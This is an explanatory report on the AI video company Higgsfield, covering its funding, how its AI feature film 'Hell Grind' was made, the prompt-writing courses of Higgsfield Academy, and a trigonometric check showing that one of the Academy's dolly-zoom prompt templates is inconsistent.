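# Higgsfield Academy and the published prompts behind the AI film "Hell Grind"

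## Higgsfield, its film and the launch of the Academy

Higgsfield is a San Francisco company that sells access to AI tools for making images and video. In May 2026 it brought "Hell Grind", a 95-minute AI-generated film, to the Marché du Film, the trade market alongside the Cannes festival. In August it promoted Higgsfield Academy, a free online training programme, and made the prompts behind the film public. A prompt is a written instruction to an AI model, in this case describing a shot.

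The Academy got most of its publicity on 17 August. Patton (2026), in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free*, an exclusive for the Hollywood trade site TheWrap, reported that the company wanted to train new filmmakers and win them as users of Cinema Studio, its AI workspace. The same day, Higgsfield (2026) announced $400 million of new investment and, in the same release, promoted the Academy as an answer to a skills gap among creators, students and businesses. The company also wrote that it had "open sourced" its flagship films, meaning that creators could open the project files in Higgsfield's workspace. The beginners' lessons are free to watch, but the homework and later lessons require a paid subscription, according to the FAQ on Higgsfield's *Learn AI video from zero*.

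A week earlier, on 10 August, Higgsfield (2026) had opened a short-film contest and published its rules. The contest offered $1 million in prizes, and any adult with an account could enter. Entrants had to generate all their images and video on the company's site, and the company recommended studying the newly opened films. The films' files, the contest, the Academy's press coverage and the funding round all became public within about a week.

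### What Higgsfield sells

A video model is an AI system that produces short clips from text, images or other video. The user writes a prompt and the model returns a clip. Each run is called a generation. A prompt can be as short as one loose sentence, but those Higgsfield publishes are detailed, like notes to a camera crew. One prompt in the Academy's prompt bank describes a crane shot in which the camera rises smoothly from 1.2 metres to 9 metres and tilts gently downward, keeping the subject in the lower third of the frame. It also tells the model not to use sideways travel, zooms or changes of speed. The heights and framing are in square brackets for users to replace with their own.

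Text prompts alone don't reliably keep a film consistent, because the same description of a character can produce a different face in the next clip. With earlier models, according to OpenAI's *How Higgsfield turns simple ideas into cinematic social videos* (2026), characters drifted, products changed shape and longer sequences broke down. Filmmakers address this by adding references, which are images, videos or saved assets supplied with the prompt to keep a person, place or object looking the same across shots. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, a column for the South African outlet Daily Maverick, describes the method as building shots from a shared library of characters and places. Cinema Studio, Higgsfield's workspace for planning and generating film scenes, now takes up to 50 references and produces clips of up to 30 seconds, according to research firm Sacra's company profile,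 *Higgsfield*. At that length, a feature film still has to be assembled from a great many clips.

Most of the models on Higgsfield's platform come from other companies. Customers can choose Google's Veo, the Chinese model Kling, or Seedance, a family of video models from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They can also run one prompt through several models side by side. Higgsfield adds camera controls, reusable characters, storyboards and software that plans a video before any model renders it. OpenAI, whose models Higgsfield also uses, describes how the planning worked in January 2026. A customer supplied a product link, an image or a rough idea. The language models GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 worked out a story arc, pacing and camera moves, and the video model Sora 2 then rendered the clip from that plan. "Users rarely describe what a model actually needs," Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief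 executive, told OpenAI, adding that they describe what they want to feel.

The company charges in credits, which customers buy through a subscription or on demand and spend each time they generate something. Better models and higher quality settings use more credits. A customer who needs ten tries to get a usable shot pays for all ten. Sacra reports that subscriptions' share of revenue has dropped from more than 90% to just over 60%, as customers buy extra generation capacity on top of their plans.

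Higgsfield's profit margins give it a reason to teach people to use its tools. In mid-2026 SaaStr, a software-business site whose fund is an early investor in Higgsfield, published an account of an interview with Mashrabov. According to that account, reselling access to other companies' models brings in real revenue but at a lower margin, and the better business is in the tools built on top, such as the cinema and marketing studios, which accounted for about 40% of usage. The Academy's film courses train people on the cinema studio. The Next Web's *Higgsfield raised $400mn at $5.4bn, four times its January valuation* (2026) describes the commercial logic this way: "Teaching people to use a tool is cheaper than selling it to them."

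This dependence on other firms' models is also a weakness, because a supplier can raise its prices, restrict access or compete directly. Sacra points out that Google and ByteDance already run their own creation tools.

### From selfie videos to a $5.4 billion valuation

Mashrabov and Yerzat Dulat founded the company in 2023, according to City AM's *Goldman and Intel back $5.4bn AI video startup*. Mashrabov had earlier co-founded AI Factory, the company behind Snapchat's face filters and Cameos feature, and he ran generative AI at Snap after Snap bought AI Factory. Dulat is chief technology officer. Higgsfield also counts Mahi de Silva as a co-founder. He is a Silicon Valley veteran who worked at Apple and VeriSign and later ran the video app company Triller.

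Patton's article calls de Silva the chief executive, which is almost certainly a mistake. Higgsfield gave that title to Mashrabov in its release of the same day, as did the speaker biography on the Milken Institute's *Alex Mashrabov* page. De Silva is chief strategy officer, the title used in the company's 2025 funding announcement, which MarTech Series carried, and in the conference biography on IPEM's *Mahi De Silva* page, which also lists de Silva as a board member.

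Forbes used the same title in a less flattering story in February 2026. Higgsfield had sent creators a kit of promotional videos, and some of the clips were not AI-generated. They appeared to be templates from the stock-footage site Envato with Higgsfield's logo added. De Silva told Forbes that a marketing employee had made the kit for "ideation purposes" and that it was sent by mistake. The episode has no direct bearing on the Academy, but it is a reason to treat the company's promotional claims with some care.

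In April 2024, Higgsfield announced $8 million in seed funding and launched Diffuse, a phone app that turned selfies into short personalised videos. McKay reported in *Higgsfield AI Raises $8M to Bring Personalized AI to Social Media Video* that the company planned to make its own model more controllable and realistic. Neither the app nor the model became the company's business. Mashrabov later told SaaStr that the company spent most of the seed money on consumer products before accepting that AI could not yet keep consumers coming back.

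The current web platform dates from March 2025. It, too, first ran on Higgsfield's own model, but new video models were coming out almost weekly, and within weeks the company switched to offering models from across the industry. It then added features in response to its users. Camera controls came first, because creative directors were rejecting AI video whose camera work lacked clear intention. One-click visual effects came next, then tools for whole commercial projects, and in 2026 software agents that carry out much of the marketing work.

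Mashrabov concluded from these years that, by his estimate, tens of millions of people want to make and sell video but only hundreds of thousands will ever learn to prompt. Higgsfield therefore built much of its product to hide prompts from the customer. The Academy, by contrast, teaches prompt-writing to the smaller group who are willing to learn.

Higgsfield raised $50 million in September 2025. On 15 January 2026, Reuters' *AI video startup Higgsfield hits $1.3 billion valuation with latest funding* (2026) reported another $80 million. A round on 17 August, led by the investment firm DST Global, added $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Goldman Sachs's growth-equity arm and Intel Capital also took part. BNN Bloomberg (2026) attributed the jump in valuation to growing demand for AI-generated marketing and media content.

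The revenue figures that accompany these rounds are run rates, which project a recent month over a full year. Mashrabov told SaaStr that Higgsfield adds a twelfth of its annual subscriptions, its monthly subscriptions and the last four weeks of on-demand purchases, then multiplies the total by 12. By that method, the $700 million Higgsfield announced in August represents about $58 million in a month. The Next Web cautioned that a run rate makes a fast-growing company look better than it is. If customers leave, the year's actual revenue will be lower than the run rate.

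TheWrap reported a run rate of $500 million and 26 million users, while the release from the same day gave $700 million and "more than 30 million" users. TheWrap's figures are probably out of date. According to SaaStr, Higgsfield passed $500 million in June, and at the growth it was reporting, two-month-old figures would be too low by about this much. Sacra puts the run rate at $1 billion in September and estimates $1.35 billion for the end of October 2026.

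Reports differ on who the customers are. The Next Web reported that businesses supplied less than a quarter of revenue in January and most of it by August, while SaaStr reported Mashrabov as saying that agencies had made up roughly 70% since early on. The difference may come from how customers were classified, for instance if small agencies buy individual plans. Either way, most of the money in mid-2026 came from advertising and marketing work, and filmmaking served as a showcase.

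### The two films

"Hell Grind" is an action fantasy about four street thieves, Roco, Lulu, Jax and Rein, whose failed museum heist opens a portal to the underworld and sends them to places such as a Tibetan temple and feudal Japan. Aitore Zholdaskali directed it and wrote it with Adilkhan Yerzhanov, a director whose work has twice been in the official programme at Cannes. The two made the film entirely on Higgsfield, according to JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film*. Screen Daily listed a private industry preview on 16 May 2026 and a full premiere at the Cinema Olympia on 21 May, which JoBlo described as a market screening. The film was not an official selection of the Cannes festival. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the project tested whether AI was "ready for primetime" and could sustain an entire feature. According to Patton, the film was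 criticised for its nonsensical plot, though some audiences admired the visuals.

"The Cully Hill Boys", which followed in August, is a 110-minute action comedy about struggling East London rappers who steal a boat for a music video, find it full of cash and end up between rival crime cartels. The cast includes AI likenesses that the company licensed from four real people: the mixed martial arts fighters Israel Adesanya and Quinton "Rampage" Jackson and the online personalities N3on and Matt "MK" Kiatipis. The PR Net's *Higgsfield AI Premieres "The Cully Hill Boys", the World's First Feature Film* covered the New York premiere and billed the film as the first fully AI-generated feature with licensed likenesses. According to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026), the film took four weeks and $2 million to make, and half of the budget went on AI tokens,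 the units in which providers measure the use of their models. Semafor considered the script the best part of the film and noted that a human screenwriter wrote it.

Patton reports that Higgsfield regards its feature films as teaching tools. The company does not present itself as a film studio on the basis of either film.

### When the Academy opened

The Academy was running before August, although TheWrap dates its launch to that month. On 20 July, *Higgsfield Academy* (2026), an article in the Costa Rican outlet La Prensa Libre, described its courses, certificates, practice exercises and a grant scheme for filmmakers. It called one course, Higgsfield's *The AI Filmmaking Pipeline*, the Academy's flagship. The article mistakes "Hell Grind" for the name of a creators' collective, but nobody could have listed the courses in such detail before they existed. Higgsfield also counted more than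 400,000 visitors to the courses by 17 August, which would be a great many for a programme two weeks old.

Higgsfield does seem to have released the films' working files in August. In its contest post of 10 August, the company wrote that it had opened three of its projects ahead of the competition, but gave no exact date. The three were "Hell Grind", "The Cully Hill Boys" and "Zephyr", which is about a squad of heroes defending their city from an alien invasion. TheWrap probably conflated the two events because the prompts were the newsworthy part and the company was promoting them alongside the courses.

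When an owner publishes a project in this way, Higgsfield calls it an Open Project. On its grants page, the company defines the term as the final result together with the prompts, settings, assets and brief behind it, all of which visitors can see without an account.

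## How "Hell Grind" was made

Higgsfield planned "Hell Grind" as a series. The team made a first episode, which runs 22 or 25 minutes depending on the source, and then extended the story to a feature in the weeks before Cannes. Much of the coverage doesn't distinguish between making the episode and making the feature. The fullest description of the method and the much-quoted count of 16,181 generations are about the first episode, while the budget and the two-week schedule are Higgsfield's figures for the feature.

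The crew had 15 directors, cinematographers and editors. Most worked together in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and a few joined remotely, Mashrabov told Screen International, the magazine behind Screen Daily. The publicity names Zholdaskali as the director, but several people each directed a part of the film. An AI filmmaker who writes a newsletter as pjace interviewed two of them about the first episode for *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*, which gives the number of directors as four in some places and five in others. The feature had six, according to Higgsfield's description of its video production diary, which appears with an automated summary on Video Highlight's *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*. The critic John Bleasdale writes in The New World's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* that he looked for the film on IMDbPro, the industry's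 credits database, and found nobody listed.

The directors of "Hell Grind" worked by writing prompts and judging the results. When they wanted another take, they changed the prompt and ran it again instead of asking an actor, as Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* describes.

### The script

Higgsfield presents the script as human work. According to Westfield's *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real*, the company used AI to write only a few short filler moments, which Mashrabov thought were noticeably weaker than the rest.

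In the description of the production diary's first video, however, Higgsfield promises to show "how we wrote the script with a custom screenwriting skill" and links to the files so that viewers can use them too. A skill here is a set of instructions that an AI assistant loads for one kind of task. According to the summary on Video Highlight, the team finalised the script in three days with a system called "Claw", probably a mishearing of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

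Both accounts could be partly true. Mashrabov told Screen International that the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years, so they may have used the AI tool only at the end, to shape an existing story into a feature. Still, three days of work with a screenwriting tool seems like more than a few filler moments would take.

Before generating any footage for the first episode, the team finished a script and a director's treatment, a document describing how the film should look and feel. They then split the script between four directors. To keep the designs consistent, they used an AI coding tool to build a small app for sharing character designs, location pictures and mood boards.

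### The models

Higgsfield's press release, which appears in The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, lists three models: ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Higgsfield's own Soul Cinema and Soul Cast. The directors' interview and the production diary mention several other tools.

| Tool | Maker | Job on the film |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Video clips, including the characters' performances and voices |
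| Soul Cinema | Higgsfield | Mood boards, master images of locations, still frames to anchor clips |
| Soul Cast | Higgsfield | Characters and their reference sheets |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | Extra camera angles on a location |
| GPT Image 2.0 | OpenAI | Character images for the feature |
| Claude | Anthropic | Turning the script and position maps into prompts |
| Blender | Blender Foundation | Simple 3D maps of where characters stand |
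| DaVinci Resolve | Blackmagic Design | Colour matching and film texture |

The film's pictures seem to have come from models available on Higgsfield, but the crew planned shots in one outside program and finished them in another. The company's claim that it created the film "end-to-end" on the platform is therefore only loosely true.

It's also hard to tell how much of the film's consistency came from Higgsfield's own models. Higgsfield's *Cinema Studio 2.5* presents Soul Cast as a way to create AI actors and reuse them in later projects. Higgsfield describes Soul Cinema as an in-house model for cinematic visuals that keeps characters consistent when combined with Soul ID, a feature that learns a real person's face from 20 or more photographs. King of Computer Media's *Behind the Scenes of Hell Grind, the First AI Feature Film* (2026) credits Soul Cinema with keeping the characters and their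 world consistent, and Soul Cast only with managing the cast. But TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 hits Cannes with 95-minute AI film Hell Grind* (2026), reporting on a showcase hosted by ByteDance's cloud business, credits Seedance. Higgsfield's diary assigns character work to GPT Image 2.0, so the team may have relied less on Soul Cast after the first episode.

### Why characters and places drift

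Video models generally start from random noise and refine it step by step into a clip that fits the prompt. Many faces fit "a young thief in a red jacket", and each run starts from different noise with no information from the previous clip, so the thief's face changes from clip to clip. Rooms change too, because a written description of a museum hall leaves open how many columns it has and what stands behind the camera.

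A longer description of a face rules out more possibilities, but it always fits more than one face. A picture specifies far more, including proportions that nobody could put into words, and the model must then produce a clip that matches both the picture and the text. In a guide from 9 July, Higgsfield (2026) advises users to make a better reference sheet instead of writing a longer prompt if a character's face changes between scenes.

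The "Hell Grind" team built its references before shooting anything. Each character had detailed sheets with front views, back views, close-ups and props such as skateboards. The back views matter because a front portrait doesn't show the back of a jacket, so the model would generate a different one each time the character turned around. The team also made sheets showing each character in many emotional and physical states.

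The directors used Soul Cinema to generate one master image of the museum where the heist takes place. They then used Nano Banana Pro to produce views of the same building from five angles, and joined these into a collage that Seedance could use as a reference. The museum changes during the story, so they made three versions of it: intact, wrecked by battle, and dark for the climax.

These pictures determined how people and places looked but gave much less control over where the characters stood. To set those positions, the team built rough 3D versions of the locations in Blender and added plain coloured shapes for the characters, pink for Lulu and brown for the monster. They uploaded these layouts to Claude, which combined them with the script and wrote out the positions as instructions for Seedance.

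Malik Zenger, who directed the Viking film "Mork" for Higgsfield, told pjace about two further tricks. One was to blur the small faces on full-length reference figures, because the model otherwise drew on them and gave the character exaggerated, cartoonish features. The other was to generate a wide shot of a room after a fight, take a screenshot, and use it as the background for the closer shots, so that the overturned tables stayed in the same place.

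Even with references, some shots needed hundreds of attempts before the positions and action made sense. Mashrabov told Screen International that there was "definitely a feeling of a slot machine" about complex scenes with several characters.

De Silva told TheWrap that someone who pastes a Higgsfield prompt into another service will probably lose the visual coherence between scenes, and called this "part of our magic". References help explain the loss, because the prompts use saved characters and locations, and a service without those assets receives only the text.

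### Three thousand words for fifteen seconds

The prompts were often around 3,000 words long, and each produced about 15 seconds of footage, according to Creative Bloq. They opened with standard text that set the visual style, the type of camera and lens, and the lighting. Lighting was reportedly the key to avoiding the look of "AI slop", a dismissive term for AI images and video that seem artificial or careless. The prompts also had to specify that objects obey gravity and inertia, with phrases like "no floating props", because a video model learns from footage how objects tend to look and move and can still produce a cup that hangs in the air.

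A 95-minute film contains 380 stretches of 15 seconds. A 3,000-word prompt for each stretch comes to about 1.1 million words in total, or 5,400 words a day for each of 15 people over two weeks, before any rewriting. Much of this text was probably repeated across prompts, and Claude wrote a good part of the rest.

pjace reprints only one complete prompt, which is from "Mork" and is just under 600 words long. It first defines the references, including a scarred warlord and a dark feasting hall. It then has a technical block on light, camera and skin texture, followed by the scene's action and then its sounds.

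The technical block looks like a leftover from making character sheets. It rules out other people and handheld props, although the scene has ten diners, some waving goblets and drumsticks. It also specifies flat, even light from the front in a hall that the same prompt describes as nearly dark with no fill light. If the team used the prompt in this form, the model could not have followed all of its instructions. A long prompt is therefore not necessarily precise, and some of this one's text may have had little effect.

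### Generating, choosing and cutting

Seedance generated most of the footage for the first episode in 15-second segments. For each scene, the directors began with a prompt that established the setting and each character's position, then generated extreme close-ups for the dialogue. They wrote pauses between the lines. When a prompt contained too much dialogue, Seedance sped up the performance to fit it all in, which made the movements unnatural.

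No actors performed the roles. For the voices, the directors put a one-sentence description of the speaker in every prompt, such as "Deep Japanese voice", and Seedance matched it to a ready-made voice. Non-human characters took more trial and error. Describing voices in words alone was a weaker method than the one the team used for faces, and the voices seem to have been inconsistent as a result. A reviewer published by Westfield heard one character switch between a British and an American accent. Seedance can also fit a recording of an actor to a character's face, which pjace recommends.

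The filmmakers then chose 253 final shots for the first episode from 16,181 generations, or about 64 generations per shot. The rejected clips had faults such as misdirected eyes, stiff expressions and continuity errors, according to King of Computer Media.

The directors described far less waste. They told pjace that they could pick the best three or four cuts out of every 20 generations, or one for every five to seven attempts. The two rates are consistent if these picks were only a first selection and about one in ten of them reached the finished episode. The larger count may also include tests and abandoned scenes, which a director describing a normal working day would leave out.

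Each director assembled a sequence on their own computer and sent it to a lead editor as an XML file, which lists the clips and where they go. The lead editor combined the sequences into a master version. The team then matched the colours in DaVinci Resolve and added grain, glow and halation, the soft halo that bright lights leave on photographic film. They did little conventional effects work.

For the feature, each team planned to produce 2.5 minutes of usable footage a day for two weeks, with feedback from the lead editor along the way. Excluding the 25-minute first episode, they had 70 minutes to make, or 5 finished minutes a day. If each of the six directors led a team and met the target, they would have had three times the footage they needed.

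### Do the footage figures add up?

The 253 final shots in 25 minutes average about 6 seconds each. If all 16,181 generations had been 15 seconds long, they would have come to 67 hours of video for the first episode. Westfield gives about 100 hours for the whole film, which would leave only 33 hours for the other 70 minutes.

Two explanations could reconcile these figures. The first episode may have used most of the footage because the team was still learning. The rest of the film would then have needed about 28 minutes of raw video for each finished minute, compared with about 160 for the first episode. Alternatively, most clips may have been much shorter than 15 seconds. If the rest of the film took as many generations per minute as the first episode, the total would be about 61,500 clips, and 100 hours of footage would average just under 6 seconds per clip.

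The 100 hours may also be an extrapolation from the first episode rather than a measurement, since multiplying the film's 95 minutes by the ratio of 64 gives 101 hours. That calculation would be sound only if the average clip was about as long as the average final shot.

### What it cost

Higgsfield puts the total cost at under $500,000, including $400,000 for the computing power to run the models. JoBlo printed a version of the same press release with the same costs but a running time of 80 minutes, which was also the target in the production diary. King of Computer Media reports that the first episode's generations cost $69,000 but gives no source.

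| Basis | Cost per finished minute |
|---|---|
| Whole budget, 95 minutes | about $5,300 |
| Whole budget, 80 minutes | about $6,250 |
| Compute only, 95 minutes | about $4,200 |
| First episode's generations, 25 minutes | about $2,800 |

If the $69,000 figure is right, each generation cost a little over $4 and each final shot about $270. The first episode would then account for 17% of the compute budget and 26% of the running time. This suggests that the episode didn't use most of the footage, and makes short clips the more likely explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because the $400,000 may also cover images and other processing, and may not include the first episode at all.

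It is also unclear whether these figures are the footage's retail price in credits or its lower internal cost. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* describes the $500,000 as what the generations "cost (or would cost)" on the platform. The diary's description mentions 10 million credits. If those correspond to the $400,000, each credit cost 4 cents.

After compute, less than $100,000 remains. Divided among 15 people, that is at most about $6,700 each, with nothing left for software, music or the premiere. This could plausibly pay a crew in Almaty for a few weeks, but not for several years of writing as well. In-house staff may have been on Higgsfield's payroll anyway.

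The company's next feature, "The Cully Hill Boys", cost much more than "Hell Grind", at about $18,000 a minute according to Semafor, half of it for AI processing. Licensing real people's likenesses may explain some of the difference in total cost, but the processing alone cost more than twice as much per minute as it did for "Hell Grind".

### What the 14 days leave out

The press release refers to "a 14-day generation window". Later coverage often treated this as the time it took to make the film. TechNode, for example, reported that the team completed it in 14 days, while Futurism wrote that it "supposedly" took two weeks.

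The two weeks did not include the writing, by Mashrabov's own account. They also did not include the preparation, since the first diary video covers the script, characters, shared asset board and shot list, and ends as the team is about to start day one. In that video, the company gives itself "less than a month" for the whole feature. The first episode was already finished, and Higgsfield calls the new work "Episode 2", so the crew began with a tested method and, presumably, reference sheets for the main characters. It is unclear whether the two weeks included the final edit, sound and colour.

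The work was still very fast. Seedance 2.0 became available to Higgsfield's users in April 2026, according to King of Computer Media, and the full film premiered on 21 May. Unless the company had early access, it generated all the Seedance footage, including the first episode, within about seven weeks.

Some filmmakers who admire the method dislike how people advertise its speed. pjace complains that the "made this in a few days" story is hurting AI studios because clients now expect the same speed. A major studio had asked for an advertisement made that quickly that same week.

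### The $50 million comparison

Mashrabov says a comparable film would cost about $50 million to make by traditional means, a hundred times what Higgsfield spent. Bleasdale wrote in The New World that the figure "might be true. Or not." In the press release, Mashrabov names no comparable film and gives no breakdown of the $50 million.

A fantasy film with monsters, large battles and scenes in feudal Japan would be expensive to shoot, and $50 million is a plausible budget. But that budget would also buy known actors and closely controlled effects, which "Hell Grind" doesn't have. The comparison assumes that the two films would be equally good, but even Westfield's fairly sympathetic reviewer noticed a character holding a slice of pizza as if for the first time. Most of the filmmakers Higgsfield wants to reach could never raise $50 million, so without AI they would make a smaller film or none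 at all.

Chuck Russell, who directed "The Mask" and whose new company has a partnership with Higgsfield, gave a lower estimate. He said in the production diary that similar material would cost at least $5 million to make traditionally, according to the summary on Video Highlight. He may have meant only the first episode, in which case the full film would cost about $20 million at the same rate. On those figures, Higgsfield made the film for between a tenth and a fortieth of the traditional cost.

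## What the Academy teaches and how its prompts work

In July 2026, the Academy's main film course consisted of written lessons with graded tests. By October, the catalogue was mostly short videos. The method it taught stayed much the same through November. Learners first make and approve pictures of their characters, places and props, then write prompts that refer to those pictures.

### The courses from July to November

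The July version of *The AI Filmmaking Pipeline* had three sections, each ending with a test that Higgsfield graded at 80%. Learners also did practical tasks in the live studio, where the software ticked off a task only after detecting that they had done it. For the final project, they made a scene for a film of their own, from the project folders to a finished Seedance shot. Those who finished received a certificate that anyone could verify online. Learners had to know Cinema Studio already and have Claude Cowork, a version of Anthropic's assistant that works with files on the user's own computer.

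The company then retired its old courses and rebuilt the Academy around video, according to *What's new*, Higgsfield's running list of product changes. Each prompt appears in a corner of the video when the lesson reaches it, and learners can copy it then or find it later in a side panel. The entry is undated, but it comes just before the film contest opened on 10 August. La Prensa Libre was still describing the old courses on 20 July, so the redesign probably took place between those dates. That may be another reason why TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’ Wants to Teach You How* dates the Academy's launch to August.

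One of the new courses, Higgsfield's *Blockbuster 4K*, took over the old flagship's name as its subtitle. It had ten lessons by 11 August. Learners watch a new short film, rather than "Hell Grind", and then see how its makers wrote the script with Claude, built the assets and generated each scene, including a sea battle, a desert chase and a scene with a talking parrot.

By 11 October, the Academy's front page featured four film courses:

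| Course | Level | Modules | Length | What learners make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster 4K | Intermediate | 10 | 40 min | A short film that moves through several worlds |
| Build an Ultra-Realistic Short Film in 4K | Intermediate | 19 | 33 min | A football drama |
| Add AI VFX to Real Footage | Advanced | 11 | 12 min | Effects on footage from an ordinary camera |
| Make an AI Animated Short | Intermediate | 11 | 17 min | One story in eight visual styles |

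Together they last 102 minutes, an average of two minutes per module. That is enough time to watch someone else make decisions, but most of the learning would have to come from the quiz and practical step that Higgsfield says follow every section.

The current beginners' course, "AI Creation: First Steps", came out in mid-October. It has an introduction and seven lessons. The list of product changes gives the total length as 1 hour 42 minutes, while the course page gives 90 minutes, perhaps because it leaves out the introduction. Learners make a video in the first lesson, which takes one minute. Each lesson shows which model and settings to use and comes with a PDF guide. The homework Higgsfield lists is to make a video, a product photo and a video advertisement, so two of the three tasks are commercial.

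To unlock the next lesson, learners submit images or videos they generated within the past three days. Nobody grades these submissions, so the certificate, which learners can share on LinkedIn, is evidence that someone did the tasks but not that they did them well. The July certificate probably meant more, because its course included three graded tests.

### The parts of a prompt

Higgsfield's *Turning thoughts into a prompt*, a lesson from the July course, divides a shot into six decisions: subject, action, setting, light, camera and constraints. Because "constraints" covers several things, the table below splits it into continuity, exclusions and the end frame. The table's shot is invented, but the names beginning with @, which stand for saved pictures, are examples from the course.

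| Part | Wording | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | @char_HG_jaxx in a torn jacket, holding @prop_HG_phone | A different face or phone in each clip |
| Place | On the steps of @loc_HG_museum_front | A different museum |
| Action | Jax walks down three steps, stops and looks at the phone | The model chooses the movement |
| Camera | Moves from 4 metres to 2 metres away at chest height | An unwanted orbit, zoom or cut |
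| Light | One street lamp on the left, with soft shadows falling to the right | Shadows that point in several directions |
| Continuity | The left sleeve is torn and the phone stays in the right hand | The jacket mends itself between shots |
| Exclusions | No other people, no captions, no floating objects | Passers-by, or text on the screen |
| End frame | Hold on Jax's face and the phone, both in focus | The clip stops in the middle of a movement |

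The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and may do so differently next time. Higgsfield's example is the phrase "hot summer day", which doesn't specify where the sun is or what shape the shadows have. The company also advises writers to prefer concrete nouns that a model can draw, such as "weathered wood siding", to praise such as "beautiful", which could describe almost any house.

Higgsfield's *How to make a cinematic AI short film with Seedance 4K* (2026) recommends including physical constraints in every prompt, specifying that shadows fall where an object touches a surface and that nothing floats. It also recommends limiting the sound to what the characters could hear, such as footsteps or a soft click, instead of adding generic music.

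The end frame matters mostly to the editor. A clip that settles on a steady composition gives the editor somewhere to cut, and the last frame can serve as a reference for the next shot. Several of the Academy's camera templates therefore finish with an instruction to slow down and hold.

For a clip with more than one shot, Higgsfield advises putting the number of shots, the total length and the aspect ratio at the top of the prompt, then numbering the shots and describing the action in each one. Without that structure, the model determines where one action stops and the next begins.

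The July lesson includes an instruction file called Leera, which learners can load into Claude so that it writes location prompts for them. Claude sorts the learner's rough idea into the six parts and marks each one as explicit, implied or missing. It then asks two or three questions, or proposes a default and labels it as such. It also checks that the place makes sense, for instance that there is only one sun and the shadows fall away from it. Finally, it writes the prompt as a single paragraph and logs every detail it added, with the reason for each.

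The log is probably the most useful part because it lets the user approve or remove each detail Claude has added. A language model will readily add rain, neon signs or a slow push-in unless told not to, and a user who sees only the finished paragraph may not notice. When the user asks for a change, Claude rewrites the whole prompt, because moving the sun to the horizon, for example, also alters the shadows and colours.

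Higgsfield stresses that length alone doesn't make a prompt better. Each clause should settle a choice or prevent a known fault. The roughly 600-word prompt from "Mork" would fail this test because it rules out other people in a hall full of diners. The 3,000-word prompts for "Hell Grind" might pass, depending on how much of their standard text had any effect.

No part of this prompt structure is unique to Higgsfield. Google Cloud's *Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform video generation prompt guide* also advises users to break an idea into components, and says that not every prompt needs all of them. The Academy mainly adds a routine for making a film with many shots, in which the same people and places must reappear.

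### What the @ names bring into a prompt

Higgsfield calls a saved character, location or prop an Element. The user uploads reference pictures once and gives them a name. Typing @ in a later prompt brings up the saved Elements, and choosing one attaches its pictures to that generation. The user can then focus the prompt on what happens in the shot.

The names follow a fixed pattern, which learners practise in Higgsfield's *Name your assets*. A prefix gives the type, a short code gives the film, and the rest describes the asset. For example, @loc_HG_museum_front is the front of the museum in "Hell Grind". The pattern is more useful for a feature than for a film with three assets, because a feature may have hundreds, several people may be using them at once, and Claude writes many of the prompts. If two characters have similar names, Claude can pick the wrong one, and the team may not notice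 until it has paid for the clip.

A picture becomes an Element only after the learner inspects, approves, names and uploads it. Higgsfield's *The pipeline, end to end* says learners follow this order because Seedance works from the actual pixels of the reference, so a flaw in the still picture gets worse in motion. Learners also build the location before they judge a character in it, because a face that looks fine on a plain background may look pasted on in a dark hall.

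The guide from 9 July describes what a good reference looks like. Characters and props go on a plain grey background, which preserved edges and shading better than white or black in Higgsfield's tests. Each prop needs front, side and back views. Locations work better from a three-quarter angle than from straight ahead, because the picture gives the model more information about depth.

A prompt is therefore incomplete without its assets. The name @char_HG_jaxx attaches the character's pictures only on Higgsfield, so someone who copies the text elsewhere gets the action, the light and the camera work, but not Jax's face.

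By Higgsfield's definition of an Open Project, the "Hell Grind" page should show the film with its prompts, settings, assets and brief. TheWrap reports that users can study how each scene was constructed and then change it. The contest site promotes the films under a heading about Higgsfield's "open sourced projects". It is unclear from these descriptions whether the project includes the rejected generations or only the final shots. The first episode took about 64 generations per final shot, and a learner who sees only the winning prompt can't tell what the director changed along the way, or whether the final shot was a lucky run of an unchanged prompt.

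### A dolly zoom that doesn't add up

The Academy's prompt bank had 46 camera examples in October, each describing a single move. The dolly zoom template is just under 80 words long, and its numbers are inconsistent, which anyone can check with school trigonometry.

In a dolly zoom, the camera moves towards a person while the lens zooms out. If the two changes balance, the person stays the same size and the background seems to stretch away. In Higgsfield's template, the camera moves from 6 metres to 2.5 metres while the field of view, the angle the lens takes in, widens from 18 to 84 degrees. The template also requires the subject's head to stay "EXACTLY constant" in size.

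At a distance *d* and with a field of view *a*, the width of the scene that fits in the frame is:

width = 2 × *d* × tan(*a*/2)

This gives 2 × 6 × tan 9°, or 1.9 metres, at the start and 2 × 2.5 × tan 42°, or 4.5 metres, at the end. The frame takes in more than twice as much of the scene by the end, so the person shrinks to 1.9/4.5, or about 42%, of their original size on screen. Shoulders half a metre wide would go from about a quarter of the frame's width to a ninth.

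For the person to stay the same size, the width has to stay at 1.9 metres. There are two simple ways to fix the end of the shot:

| | Distance | Field of view | Frame width at the subject | Subject's size on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 m | 18° | 1.9 m | 100% |
| End, as printed | 2.5 m | 84° | 4.5 m | 42% |
| End, with a new angle | 2.5 m | about 42° | 1.9 m | 100% |
| End, with a new distance | about 1.06 m | 84° | 1.9 m | 100% |

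The two corrections would look quite different. A doorway 10 metres behind the person would shrink to a little over half its original size with the new angle, and to about a quarter with the new distance. If the camera moves at a steady speed and the angle widens steadily from 18 to 42 degrees, the person shrinks to about 84% of their original size halfway through and then grows back. To prevent this, the angle has to widen at a varying rate.

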